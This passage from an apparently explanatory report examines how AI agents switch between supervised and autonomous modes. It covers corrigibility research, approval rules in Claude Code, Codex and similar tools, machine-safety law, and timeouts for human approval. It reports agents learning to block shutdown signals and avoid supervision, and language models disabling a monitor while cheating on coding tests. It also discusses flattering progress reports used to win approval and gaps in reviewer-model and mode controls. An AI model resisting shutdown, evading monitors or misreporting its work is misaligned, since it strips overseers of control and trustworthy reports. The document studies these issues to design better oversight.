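Cullen and colleagues trained agents in this way by giving them less reward each time they chose a game length they had already chosen. In simple grid worlds, the agents learned to vary the length at random and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

Thorstad objects that this can waste much of an agent's ability. In one example, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to extend it to five and collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but the trained one presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss. The loss matters when the extra time would be welcome, though a person could then extend the game for the agent. Hudson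 adds that the agent may treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's paper, published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives a method for turning nearly any goal into one that accepts correction. It has five steps:

1. The designer lets the agent refuse orders at no cost, so it has no reason to spend anything on blocking them.
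2. The agent predicts the total that each action would earn under the original goal if it refused any order.
3. The designer uses that prediction as the reward for the action, whether or not the agent refuses.
4. The designer adds a small bonus for accepting orders, whether or not one comes.
5. The agent receives the reward after it chooses an action but before it carries it out, and it considers only this immediate reward. It therefore can't gain by later changing its goal or the way the reward is calculated.

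Hudson's orders are shutdowns and changes of goal, but the same steps can describe an order to return to supervised mode. Suppose the order is certain to come unless the agent spends 1 unit on blocking it, and the bonus is 0.5:

| Action | Value under the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse the order | 50 | 50 |
| Work and accept the order | 40 | 50.5 |
| Block the order, refusing any that comes | 49 | 49 |
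| Block the order, accepting any that comes | 49 | 49.5 |

The agent works and accepts the order. A switching charge of 3 would lower the 40 to 37 but leave the new rewards unchanged, because they are calculated as if the agent had refused. A designer could therefore charge for switches that the agent starts, and this would not make it resist orders. With the transformation, the agent would still have a reason to persuade a person to order an expanding switch, because that switch would be worth more under the original goal.

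Hudson proves that the new goal performs as well as the original until somebody sends an order. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on the agent keeping its goal, and that the surroundings respond to the agent's actions, not to its goal. As in Thornley's proposal, blocking an order must have at least a small downside for the agent. Otherwise, the agent would have no reason to avoid it.

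In the main experiment, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal. On the way, it passed a tile that sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time. It could detour to press a button that turned the signal off. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times:

| Type of agent | Accepted shutdown | Pressed the button | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 11% | 88% |
| Small reward for accepting | 6% | 11% | 86% |
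| Large reward for accepting | 9% | 11% | 86% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 63% | 48% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 3% | 11% |

The transformed agents accepted nearly every signal, and they always reached the goal when the tile was off. Most of the agents that couldn't refuse the signal learned to turn it off instead. In a variant of the grid, 80% did.

The comparison with the large reward is less informative. Accepting shutdown earned 128 points, against 32 for reaching the goal, so an agent that had learned to maximize its reward would have accepted whenever it could. These agents rarely did, which suggests that training hadn't taught them that accepting shutdown earned the reward. In a second experiment, where agents picked fruit and could accept a change of goal, the large reward worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful (agents accepted 96% of changes,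 against 98%) but less well when fruit was scarce (74%, against 95%).

The fruit experiment also shows how agents can avoid supervision. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered the change of goal. Where fruit was plentiful, standard agents picked about 7.8 supervised fruits per run and refused the change, while agents that couldn't refuse picked only 0.3 per run.

Hudson also tested prompts on three language models that had to cheat on coding tests while a monitor read their reasoning. The models could turn the monitor off, and did so in 73% of cases when their goal was to pass without getting caught, but in only 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal. However, that prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling" it, so they may just have been following an instruction.

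The transformation requires the agent to know what reward it would get for refusing, so it must sometimes actually refuse during training. If training then fails to teach the new goal, the agent has an easy way to resist. Hudson replies that training always rewards accepting more than refusing for the same action, so it should encourage acceptance even in an agent that doesn't consistently pursue a goal.

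Hudson also extends the method to the scripts and agents that an agent creates, which compensating payments don't cover. The extension penalizes the agent for creating anything that wouldn't accept correction. It assumes the designer can list the actions that create such things, and Hudson leaves a full definition of those actions to future work.

### Approval outside the agent

*The Law of Stop* concludes that regulators should rely on permissions and barriers outside the agent, because nobody can guarantee a stop from inside it. For a change of mode, this means that other software enforces an approval requirement. The agent can't enter autonomous mode without approval, and an order to return takes effect whether or not the agent cooperates. The requirement doesn't change the agent's goals, so the charge for an order stays at 10 units.

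It doesn't remove those 10 units either. Soares and colleagues think it's unwise to build an agent that has a reason to resist but lacks the means, because a capable agent may find a way its designers missed. In a simple example, Hudson's agents that couldn't refuse shutdown learned to prevent the signal instead.

When a switch needs external approval, the agent can affect the outcome only by influencing the person who decides. For an agent in supervised mode with five hours left, approval to act alone is worth 10 units. If a flattering progress report raises the chance of approval from 50% to 80%, writing it is worth 3 units. A charge of 3 units on every expanding switch, whoever starts it, would reduce this to 2.1 units, but the agent would also lose more from a temporary order to return to supervised mode.

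The approver can do more by checking the work independently. If test results come straight from the test system, the agent can't improve its chances of approval by leaving out a failure. The agent could still choose easier tests, so someone else should choose them.

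## Who may approve a switch, and in which direction

An asymmetric rule requires approval only before switches that expand an agent's authority. That approval must come from outside the agent, so the agent can't give itself more authority. Switches that restrict the agent take effect at once, so a person who sees it going wrong can restrict it without asking anyone.

### The rule in two designs

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, a July 2026 design for a personal agent, divides the agent's operating modes into six levels of autonomy. At level 0 the agent only explains, at level 3 it completes local tasks alone, and at level 5 it runs scheduled jobs while its owner is away. The agent may lower its own level when uncertainty or risk rises, but it can raise it only through a gateway that the owner controls.

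The design doesn't make clear whether an agent that lowers its own level needs consent to return. One passage requires the owner's consent for every expansion of authority, but another requires it only above a ceiling the owner has set. Suppose the ceiling is level 3 and the agent drops to level 1 for a delicate five-minute step. If it needs consent to return and the owner takes an hour to answer, it spends 65 minutes at level 1, which gives it a reason not to step down. If it can return by itself, it spends only five minutes there, but nobody else checks that the danger has passed.

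*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) applies the asymmetric rule to a whole organization. A policy determines what every agent in a given area may do, and changes to it take effect while the agents are running, so changing a policy is like switching the mode of many agents at once. An engineer drafts a permissive change, such as raising a ceiling or adding a class of actions, and two people sign it before it takes effect. One sets the agents' objectives and limits, and the other audits the policies and may not be the engineer who drafted the change.

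Either signer alone can order a restrictive change, which takes effect immediately. The others learn of it afterwards, and the change then goes through the ordinary process, which requires both signatures. Goujon also applies the minimum stay between policy changes only to permissive changes.

Goujon's reason is that "a default refusal creates no new security risk". An attacker can't steal data or money through an agent's refusal. People can also reverse a mistaken restriction, but they may not be able to reverse what an agent does with too much authority. If expanding an agent's authority requires two signatures, an attacker has to deceive or impersonate two people. If restrictions also needed two signatures, an attacker could keep a compromised agent running just by keeping one signer from answering.

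Both designs are proposals, and neither author has measured how well the rule works.

*AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that make payments, requires stronger consent for larger expansions of an agent's authority. The owner must confirm on a phone, with a face scan or fingerprint, before the software raises a spending maximum or widens the agent's scope. For smaller changes, such as allowing payments to one new address or lowering the minimum balance, the owner confirms on a review screen. Both kinds of change need the owner's digital signature.

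A rule about who may approve a switch works only if the agent cannot change the mode setting itself. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that accepts rule changes only from the user.

### When a restriction does harm

A refusal may create no security risk, but it can still leave work half finished. Suppose an agent is replacing the password of an online shop's database. It changes the password on the database, then gives the new one to the program that takes orders. If somebody switches the agent to plan mode between these steps, the agent can't complete the change or undo it. The program can't reach the database, so the shop takes no orders until a person finishes the job.

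Whether to restrict the agent immediately depends on how much harm the interruption would do. Suppose a misbehaving agent would do 1,000 units of damage, and a restriction would prevent all of it. If stopping between tasks does 10 units of damage, an immediate restriction is worthwhile when the chance of misbehaviour is above 1%. If stopping halfway through the password change does 200 units, that chance has to be above 20%. A developer who only wants to look over the agent's plan should therefore wait for the second step, but one who sees the agent deleting customer records should restrict it immediately.

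Goujon has organizations track how restrictions affect availability. The model's indicators include the share of tasks that agents complete (target above 95%) and the share of legitimate actions that the system refuses (target below 0.5%). These indicators would show that restrictions are stopping useful work, but only after the work has stopped.

A designer could reduce the harm by making a restriction block new work while still letting the agent finish or undo its current step. Someone other than the agent would have to list in advance which actions count as finishing or undoing, since an agent could describe almost anything as cleaning up. Goujon's restrictions already use controls that the signed policy provides for, so engineers could build a safe way to stop into each one.

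The asymmetric rule also makes mistaken restrictions slow to reverse. In Goujon's model, one person can revoke a permission at night, but restoring it is a permissive change and takes two signatures. An attacker who controls one signer's account can't expand any agent's authority, but can halt all the agents in an area and halt them again after each repair. Goujon gives every human role a deputy, which should shorten the wait for a signature.

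### Claude Code's rules

Claude Code follows the asymmetric rule only in part. A terminal user can enter its modes in these ways, according to Anthropic:

| Mode | What the agent may do without asking the user | How the user enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Mostly read | Shift+Tab |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the working folder | Shift+Tab |
| Plan | Read and explore, but not edit the source | Shift+Tab or a typed command |
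| Auto | Most actions, with a reviewer model checking the riskier ones | Shift+Tab, without confirmation |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | Shift+Tab, if the user enabled the mode at launch |
| Don't ask | The same as in Manual mode, but the software refuses everything else | A setting at launch |

Shift+Tab cycles through the modes in a fixed order: Manual, accept edits, plan, auto, then back to Manual. Switching from Manual to accept edits or from plan to auto expands the agent's authority and takes one keypress. These switches satisfy the asymmetric rule only because a person presses the key, so Anthropic has to keep the agent from pressing it. In auto mode, the reviewer model blocks any attempt to send keystrokes to the terminal running Claude Code, because it treats this as the agent changing its own permissions.

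The order of the modes can also make it awkward to restrict the agent. To go from accept edits back to Manual, a developer has to press the key three times, passing through plan and auto. If the developer enabled bypass mode at launch, the change takes four presses and also passes through bypass. Plan mode doesn't enforce its limits in such a session, so each of the first three presses leads to a mode that lets the agent do more without asking than accept edits does.

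The first time a user launches an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, Claude Code shows a warning and prompts the user to accept responsibility for what the agent does. It saves the answer and skips the warning in later sessions. On Linux and macOS, it also will not start in this mode with administrator rights unless it detects that it is running in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage. One launch option makes bypass mode available without activating it. The user can then enter the mode with a keypress hours later, having consented before knowing what the agent would be doing when the mode was activated.

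Don't-ask mode departs from the asymmetric rule in the other direction, because it is harder to enter than the rule requires. The rule would make it available at any time, since it never gives the agent more permission than Manual mode does, but users can't reach it with Shift+Tab.

A project can include its own settings file, which anyone who downloads the project receives. If this file could select bypass mode, a stranger's project could start an agent that follows the stranger's instructions without any checks. Claude Code therefore ignores requests for auto or bypass mode in a project's own files. Anthropic gives this reason explicitly for cloud sessions.

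The protection has two gaps. First, a project's file can still select accept-edits mode, which overrides the developer's personal default, even if that is Manual. The agent may then edit and delete files in the project folder without asking. Second, if a project's file sets auto mode, Claude Code ignores that setting, but it also ignores the developer's personal default and uses the built-in one, which in recent versions is auto for most interactive terminal sessions. If the software works as documented, a developer who chose Manual would therefore still start in auto in those sessions.

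When the agent presents a plan, the developer can accept it and use auto mode, accept it and review each edit, or tell the agent to keep planning. If auto mode is unavailable, the first option switches to accept edits mode. If the session started with bypass mode enabled, that option switches to bypass mode for the rest of the session. Pressing Shift+Tab at this prompt approves the plan, so a developer who only wants to leave plan mode has to press Escape first.

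A good plan is some evidence that the agent understands the task, but the developer's answer to the plan also determines how much authority the agent has to take actions the plan doesn't mention. Asking about the mode separately would make that decision more visible, but it would add another prompt.

An organization's administrators can turn off auto mode, bypass mode or both. When they turn off auto mode, it disappears from the Shift+Tab order, and sessions already using it leave it as soon as the new setting reaches them. Before version 2.1.251, a running session could stay in auto mode until it ended, so the change brings this control closer to the asymmetric rule. Anthropic can also turn off auto mode from its own servers. A session that receives this instruction can't return to auto mode, so the developer has to start a new session to use it again.

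If the developer changes mode while the reviewer model is checking an action, Claude Code discards the verdict unless the new mode would also have required one. It then prompts the developer or, in don't-ask mode, refuses the action. An approval from the old mode therefore can't take effect after the developer has switched to a stricter one.

An agent might try to get around its mode by delegating work to another agent. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores any mode specified in a sub-agent's definition, and the reviewer model checks the sub-agent's actions under the same rules. By default, it also blocks attempts to launch a separate autonomous agent without human approval or a sandbox.

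### The automatic return to manual approval

Claude Code makes one switch to a more restrictive mode itself, returning to permission prompts after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Users can't change either limit. The total accumulates throughout the session and resets only when it reaches twenty.

The limit on consecutive blocks and the limit on total blocks catch different patterns. If the reviewer model repeatedly blocks two actions and then allows one, it never blocks three in a row, so the prompts return only at the twentieth block, which is the 29th action it reviews. A long session can also reach the total limit when blocks are rare. If the reviewer model blocks one action in a hundred, an agent that behaves the same way throughout will reach that limit after about 2,000 reviewed actions.

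This switch restricts the agent, because a person now has to approve actions that the reviewer model could have allowed. But it also lets the developer approve a command that the reviewer model has just blocked, and users rarely reject single requests. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer model lacks information about the user's systems, in which case asking the user makes sense. If the reviewer model was right, though, the developer may approve a dangerous command.

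The return to auto mode departs more clearly from the asymmetric rule, because the developer approves only one command but the agent regains authority over many. Asking the developer separately about the mode would follow the rule more closely, and even the delayed return described earlier would be more cautious.

The switch also requires a person to be present. When Claude Code has no way to prompt anyone, it skips the blocked action and the agent keeps working, even after the reviewer model has reached a limit.

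### One setting for many tasks

The asymmetric rule doesn't specify how much work one approval should cover. In Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab changes the mode of a single session. Other products let a user change the mode of one task or of every chat on a computer.

Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, has a Review mode, in which a person approves each action, and an Autonomous mode. Users choose a mode for each type of incident and each scheduled task. A global setting caps all of them and starts at Review, so expanding the agent's authority requires both raising the cap and choosing Autonomous for the task. An administrator could restrict every task at once by lowering the cap.

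The defaults weaken this protection. New scheduled tasks start with the Autonomous setting, although the cap initially overrides it. If an administrator raises the cap for one trusted task, every scheduled task that still has its default setting may start acting alone too. Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent, stating both that a cap of Review allows only Review and that most teams leave the cap at Review while setting some triggers to Autonomous, so an administrator should test the cap before relying on it.

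Microsoft advises users to start in Review mode and watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks. They can then switch to Autonomous only for the kinds of incident where they have consistently approved its proposals. If each task has its own mode, users can let an agent with a good record at restarting test servers do so autonomously without giving it authority over production servers.

In CoCo Desktop, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, switching the mode in one chat changes it for every chat in every project on that computer, according to Snowflake's *Permission modes*. Snowflake suggests that bypassing approvals can be reasonable for repetitive work in an isolated branch of the code, and recommends the default approvals for anything from an untrusted source. A developer who does both at the same time can't follow both pieces of advice, because turning on bypass mode for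 the isolated branch also stops most of the prompts in the chat where the agent is reading an untrusted file.

A machine-wide mode makes restriction quick, since one switch brings the prompts back everywhere. However, CoCo saves the user's "Always allow" choice for each tool, and the user has to clear those choices with a separate command. Snowflake also lets administrators block bypass mode for a whole organization, which resets anyone using it to the default approvals.

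OpenAI's Codex divides the agent's authority between two controls. A sandbox limits which files and networks the agent can reach, and an approval policy determines when it has to stop and ask. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, describes three modes in the desktop app as of September 2026:

- **Ask for approval** lets the agent edit files and run routine commands in its workspace, and it asks the user before going further.
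- **Approve for me** keeps the same sandbox but sends those requests to a reviewer model.
- **Full access** lets the agent edit any file on the computer and use the network without approval.

The mode that asks for approval is always available. The other two appear in the menu only after the user enables them in the app's settings. Enabling a mode doesn't select it or change existing chats, so the user still has to choose it. This makes it less likely that the user will expand the agent's permissions by accident than with Claude Code's single key for switching modes. However, the extra step protects the user only once, because the mode then stays in the menu.

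Switching modes takes fewer steps in the terminal version of Codex. A typed command changes the mode during a session, and a launch option can turn off both the sandbox and the approvals. According to OpenAI, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files when it starts in a folder with version control, which keeps earlier copies of the files, and read-only access in other folders. The recommendation therefore depends partly on how easily the user could undo the agent's edits.

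Administrators can list the permission profiles that Codex users may select. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex then denies every other profile, including any that OpenAI adds in later versions. A list of banned modes would instead allow each new mode until someone added it to the list. The settings in *Running Codex safely* similarly restrict OpenAI's own staff to read-only access and writing within the workspace.

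### Switches without a clear direction

The asymmetric rule relies on everyone being able to tell whether a switch expands or restricts authority. A switch can do both, because authority is a set of actions and each mode can allow some that the other doesn't.

For many users of Claude Code, neither auto mode nor Manual mode is stricter in every respect. A user can save rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these, such as a rule allowing any shell command, so that a reviewer model can check the commands. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. A developer with such a rule who switches to Manual to be more careful will see more prompts for file edits, but the agent can run nearly any shell command without a check by a person or a reviewer model.

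Anthropic found in June 2026 that 5% of active command-line users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as one allowing any Python command. For almost half of these users, then, switching from auto to Manual gives the agent more authority over commands and less over edits.

Snowflake's CoCo also has overlapping modes. In bypass mode, it still asks the user before creating or running an automation, because the automation continues after the chat ends. In auto mode, it can approve the same step without asking. Switching from bypass to auto therefore restricts the agent in most respects, but it also means the agent can create and run automations without the user's approval.

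OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents also treat reviewer models differently. OpenAI calls its automatic review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. The swap doesn't change what the agent can reach without review, but it lets the agent leave the sandbox without a person's consent if the reviewer model agrees. A designer who wants people to control expansions should therefore treat the swap as an expansion.

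A cautious designer could treat a switch as expanding the agent's permissions if the new mode allows anything that the old one didn't. Some switches would then need consent in both directions. For a user with a broad saved rule, for example, Claude Code would ask before leaving auto mode as well as before entering it. The prompt could list the actions that would no longer need a check. But a person who wants to restrict the agent quickly would first have to answer a question. The software could avoid this by applying the restrictions immediately and asking only about the new permissions. In this example, file edits would need approval at once, while shell commands would still go to the reviewer model until the user answered.

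Software can't always find the new permissions by reading the setting that changed. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) examined edits to rules for sharing data between organizations. Of 84 edits to the text, 69 changed what the rules allowed or required and 15 did not. A check that treated any relaxation of the text as an expansion caught all 69, but it also flagged the other 15. A narrower check flagged only two of those 15.

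Six other edits changed only how the data was classified, not the text. Each reduced the number of fields that had to be anonymized from three to two, and a check of the text alone would have missed all six. An agent's mode has the same weakness, because the setting may still be "ask before leaving the workspace" after somebody has added the customer database to the workspace. A reliable check has to compare what the agent could do before and after the change.

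### Mode selectors on machines

Factory machines also have operating modes, and the law regulates how people switch them. Annex III of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires a mode selector on machines whose modes need different protective measures or working procedures. The selector must be lockable in each position, and each position must correspond to a single mode. Manufacturers may instead use another method that limits certain functions to certain categories of operator.

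A locked selector prevents people from switching to a more restricted mode as well as a less restricted one, so it would be dangerous without a separate way to stop the machine. The European Union therefore requires the emergency stop to work in every mode and to override the selected mode. For an AI agent, this suggests that administrators can safely lock the mode if anyone nearby can still stop the agent.

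Machine safety rules make it easier to stop a machine than to start it. The stop control overrides the start controls. If a machine has several control positions, only the one in use can run it, but any of them can stop it. Releasing the emergency stop permits a restart but must not cause one. Restarting normally takes a separate, deliberate action. Claude Code combines these two steps when it resumes auto mode after the developer approves a blocked command.

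The regulation also deals with the harm that stopping can do. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and where necessary it must trigger protective movements. A machine must not drop what it is holding. Some machines need no emergency stop, because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time or help anyone deal with the danger. The manufacturer has to work out a safe way to stop before selling the machine, so an operator doesn't have to weigh the harm of stopping in an emergency. An agent's designer could likewise work out safe ways to stop database migrations and password changes, though an agent can be stopped partway through many more kinds of work than a press or a saw can.

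For some work, such as adjusting a machine with its guard removed, operators need a more dangerous mode. The selector must then disable all other modes and allow hazardous functions only under reduced risk and through controls the operator must keep holding, such as a button that stops the function when released. If the manufacturer can't meet all of these conditions, the selector must activate other measures that keep the work area safe.

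A designer could give an AI agent temporary authority in the same way. During a database migration, the agent could act alone only while the developer kept a window open and confirmed every few minutes that the work should continue. If the developer walked away, the agent would safely finish its current step and go back to asking for approval. Claude Code's bypass mode and CoCo's machine-wide mode, however, stay on after the developer stops watching. Sustained consent would suit a risky ten-minute job, though it would defeat the purpose of an agent that works overnight.

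## When a switch cannot wait for approval

An agent that needs approval to switch modes has to wait whenever the person who can approve is asleep, in a meeting or busy with other agents. The designer must decide how long the agent should wait, what it may do in the meantime, and what happens if no answer comes.

### Office assistants that waited too long

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes software assistants that ran day and night in the authors' research group. Each assistant, called Friday, acted for one person, rescheduling meetings, ordering lunch and volunteering its user to give talks. Its hardest decision was what to tell the other attendees when its user might be late for a meeting. The user usually knew what to tell them but might not see Friday's question.

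The first version of Friday learned from each user's past choices what to do and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, even while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. Scerri and colleagues then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself, but this caused new failures. After a timeout, one Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another volunteered its user for an unwanted presentation. A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

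Both versions handed over the whole decision, first to the user and then, after the limit, to an agent that might be bad at making it. Scerri and colleagues replaced this with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of asking, waiting, buying time and deciding. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the agent, D is an action that buys time, and a number in brackets is a time limit. The first version of Friday followed the strategy H and the second followed H(5)A. A longer strategy is H(5) D H(10) A:

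1. Friday asks whether the user will attend and waits up to five minutes.
2. If no reply comes, it tells the other attendees that the meeting will start 15 minutes late.
3. It gives the user up to ten more minutes to reply.
4. If there is still no reply, it decides, for example by announcing that the user isn't coming.

The sequence ends as soon as somebody makes the decision. To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected value of each. For HA with a time limit of T, this is

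∫₀ᵀ p(t) × (Q_H − W(t)) dt + S(T) × (Q_A − W(T))

Here Q_H and Q_A are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, W(t) is the total cost of waiting until time t, p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(T) is the chance that no reply has come by time T. With rough estimates of these quantities for their own office, they got the following values:

| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA |
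|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Waiting indefinitely is the worst strategy in every row, but the size of the losses means little because it depends on the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. Buying time helps only slightly, and only when the user is in the office and likely to answer. For a large meeting with an absent user, asking first is no better than deciding at once.

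Scerri and colleagues then built a planner that chose a strategy for each situation. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. It never repeated the old version's serious mistakes. It assigned an infinite penalty to a fourth delay of the same meeting, which ruled out anything like 50 delays. Users could also set their own limits, such as forbidding Friday to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. The developers were among the users and there was no comparison group, so the trial shows that the approach worked in one office but not how much it helped.

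Some decisions didn't need a planner. When Friday chose a speaker for a research meeting, three lines of code following the HA strategy (ask the human first, then let the agent decide) closed the bidding at nearly the same time as the planner, because the circumstances varied so little. But in simulations with randomly chosen decision-makers, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases.

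### When to stop waiting

The formula for HA leads to a simple rule. The agent should keep waiting as long as

r × (Q_H − Q_A) > w(t)

where r is the rate at which replies arrive and w(t) is what waiting costs per minute at time t.

Suppose a person's decision is worth 12 units more than the agent's, and replies arrive at a rate of 0.1 a minute. Each minute of waiting gains 1.2 units on average. If the loss from waiting starts at 0.4 units a minute and rises by 0.2 each minute, it equals the gain after 4 minutes, and the agent should then stop waiting and decide.

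| The agent stops waiting after | Chance of a reply by then | Average gain over deciding at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0% | 0 |
| 4 minutes | 33% | 1.4 |
| 10 minutes | 63% | −0.2 |
| Never | 100% | −12 |

The right time limit depends heavily on where the person is. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took an average of five minutes to reply at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. With the other numbers unchanged, the agent should wait 10 minutes for someone at a desk. For someone on a handheld device, waiting gains only 0.2 units a minute, so the agent should decide at once.

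The agent may also be able to gain time. If it can bring the loss from waiting back down to 0.4 units a minute after 4 minutes, it faces the original problem again, which is worth 1.4 units, so it should give up at most 1.4 units for the delay. Each further delay of a meeting annoys the attendees more, so for a real agent, delaying again soon stops being worthwhile.

If the loss from waiting stays at 0.4 units a minute, the agent should wait indefinitely under this rule. Scerri and colleagues prove that this is right when replies arrive at a constant rate, because a reply in the next minute is then as likely after an hour of silence as it was at the start. In practice, the longer the silence, the more likely it is that the person has left. Suppose there is an even chance that the person is away for the day, and otherwise replies arrive at a rate of 0.2 a minute. The average rate is 0.1 at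 first, as before, but after 8 minutes of silence the person is probably away, and the agent should stop waiting even though the loss per minute hasn't risen.

### When the agent's decision is irreversible

The example assumes that the agent's decision is final. If a person could correct it later and recover 9 of the 12 units, waiting would protect only the other 3. Waiting would then gain 0.3 units a minute and lose at least 0.4, so the agent should act at once and let the person correct the result. An irreversible action removes the chance to correct the result, which is a form of option value, so all 12 units are at stake.

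Irreversible mistakes also tend to be larger. If acting without approval adds a 5% chance of destroying data worth 400 units, the gap between the person's decision and the agent's grows from 12 to 32 units. Waiting then gains 3.2 units a minute, and the limit rises from 4 minutes to 14.

The action is just as dangerous after the 14-minute wait. Suppose the agent could abandon it instead, with a result 15 units worse than the person's decision. That is better than acting, which is 32 units worse. This option also shortens the wait, because a reply would improve on the fallback by only 15 units. The agent should wait 5.5 minutes and then abandon the action.

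An agent can often avoid this problem by asking for approval earlier. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes deciding when to ask for help as a stopping problem. An agent that carries on may find out whether it needs help, but it also risks taking an irreversible action. Help is most useful before the agent commits itself, and may become less useful as side effects accumulate. An agent that must delete the old tables at the end of a database migration should therefore ask at the start, so that the reply can arrive during the safe steps.

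### Working while a request is pending

An agent can do other work while it waits for approval. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), escalating a decision suspends the agent until the approver responds. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) instead saves the pending action and lets the agent do other tasks. When the approval arrives, the software resumes the action with exactly the details it saved. Those details may be out of date by then, so the software should check for changes before it resumes. For example, if a person approves the deletion of a folder three hours after the request, somebody may have saved new work in it.

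Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, studied agents that lack a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. Each agent can ask the manager, search old orders, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and it can withdraw its question if the search succeeds. They show that having other work can be a reason to ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while the agent does that work. In one example, letting the agent withdraw its question lowered the average cost from 3.60 to 3.55. It also made asking early more attractive, which raised the chance that the manager had to answer from 50% to 75%. Counting questions is therefore a poor way to judge a design.

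An agent can't infer consent from old orders, even if it can use them to find a delivery time. It can still withdraw a request for more authority if it finds a way to finish the task in its current mode.

When several agents share one person, the order in which the person answers them matters too. Another example from Wang and colleagues has an urgent task whose agent has a 75% chance of finding its own answer, and a less urgent one whose agent has a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer the urgent one first. If there is also a third task that only the person can resolve, the person should start with the less urgent one, because the urgent task's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third. In simulations with three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other had an average cost 18% to 31%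 lower than three common rules for when to ask.

A long queue also means that fewer decisions are worth sending to a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that either answers a query itself or passes it to human experts. Under the best policy, the model passes a query on if its chance of answering correctly is below a threshold that depends on how many queries are already waiting. Suppose the penalty is 10 units for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a review, and 0.5 per round for each waiting query, and the experts have an even chance of clearing one query in each round. For the last query of the day, the threshold is then 90% if the queue is empty and 50% if four queries are waiting.

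The model gains authority because the experts are busy, even though it is no more reliable. That is reasonable for small mistakes. If a wrong answer causes a loss of 1,000 units, the threshold falls only from 99.9% to 99.5%, so a queue will rarely change the decision if the designer weighs serious mistakes correctly.

### When the person may not take over

A drone in flight can't pause while it waits for a reply, so somebody has to be in control at every moment. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, worked out when control should pass between a person and a machine that share a goal. Their thresholds use four quantities:

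- Δ (delta) is how much lower the remaining cost would be with the person in control.
- h is what a switch costs the person, for example in attention.
- a is what a switch costs the machine when it takes part.
- p is the chance that the person's takeover happens when the machine hasn't offered one.

An override by the person costs h and succeeds with probability p, so it beats leaving the machine in control if pΔ > h, which means Δ > h/p. A handover that both sides agree on costs h + a but always succeeds. It beats an override if (1 − p)Δ > a. In the test, h was 0.3 and a was 0.2, in units that grow with the drone's distance from its target state. Comparing the costs gives these ranges:

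| Chance of takeover (p) | Leave the machine in control | Person overrides | Agreed handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Δ below 0.43 | Δ from 0.43 to 0.67 | Δ above 0.67 |
| 0.3 | Δ below 0.5 | Never the best choice | Δ above 0.5 |

The paper's printed rule would start the handover at 0.29 in the lower row, but the break-even point calculated from the paper's costs is 0.5.

An override can be the best choice only if p is at least h/(h + a), which is 0.6 here. With a less attentive person, an agreed handover is the better choice. If the machine doesn't offer a handover, an override is still worth trying when Δ exceeds h/p. A low p is a reason to make an AI agent ask for help instead of relying on someone to notice a problem and step in.

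When the person is in control, the person and the machine should switch to machine control only if the machine would do better by more than h + a, which is 0.5. The threshold for switching back is different, so this works like a two-threshold rule.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the policy on a simulated drone that had three seconds to descend to a target height. The simulated person corrected errors faster than the machine but at a higher cost. The value of p was 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the descent and 0.4 near the end.

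| Policy | Average cost | Switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new policy | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always the person | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always the machine | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Person takes over when the error exceeds a limit | 55.3 | 0.9 | 41% |

The new policy saved 6% compared with the person alone and 11% compared with the machine alone. The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35% and 47%, which don't match these results. The simple error limit did worse than never switching because it didn't account for switching costs or the chance of a takeover.

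The policy was given the exact value of p, and no real person took part. In use, Banik and Hovakimyan would estimate p from how often the person overrides the machine. But someone who watches closely and sees nothing wrong also rarely overrides, so this method can mistake satisfaction for inattention. As the machine improved, the estimate would fall even if the person stayed equally alert.

### What should happen at the timeout

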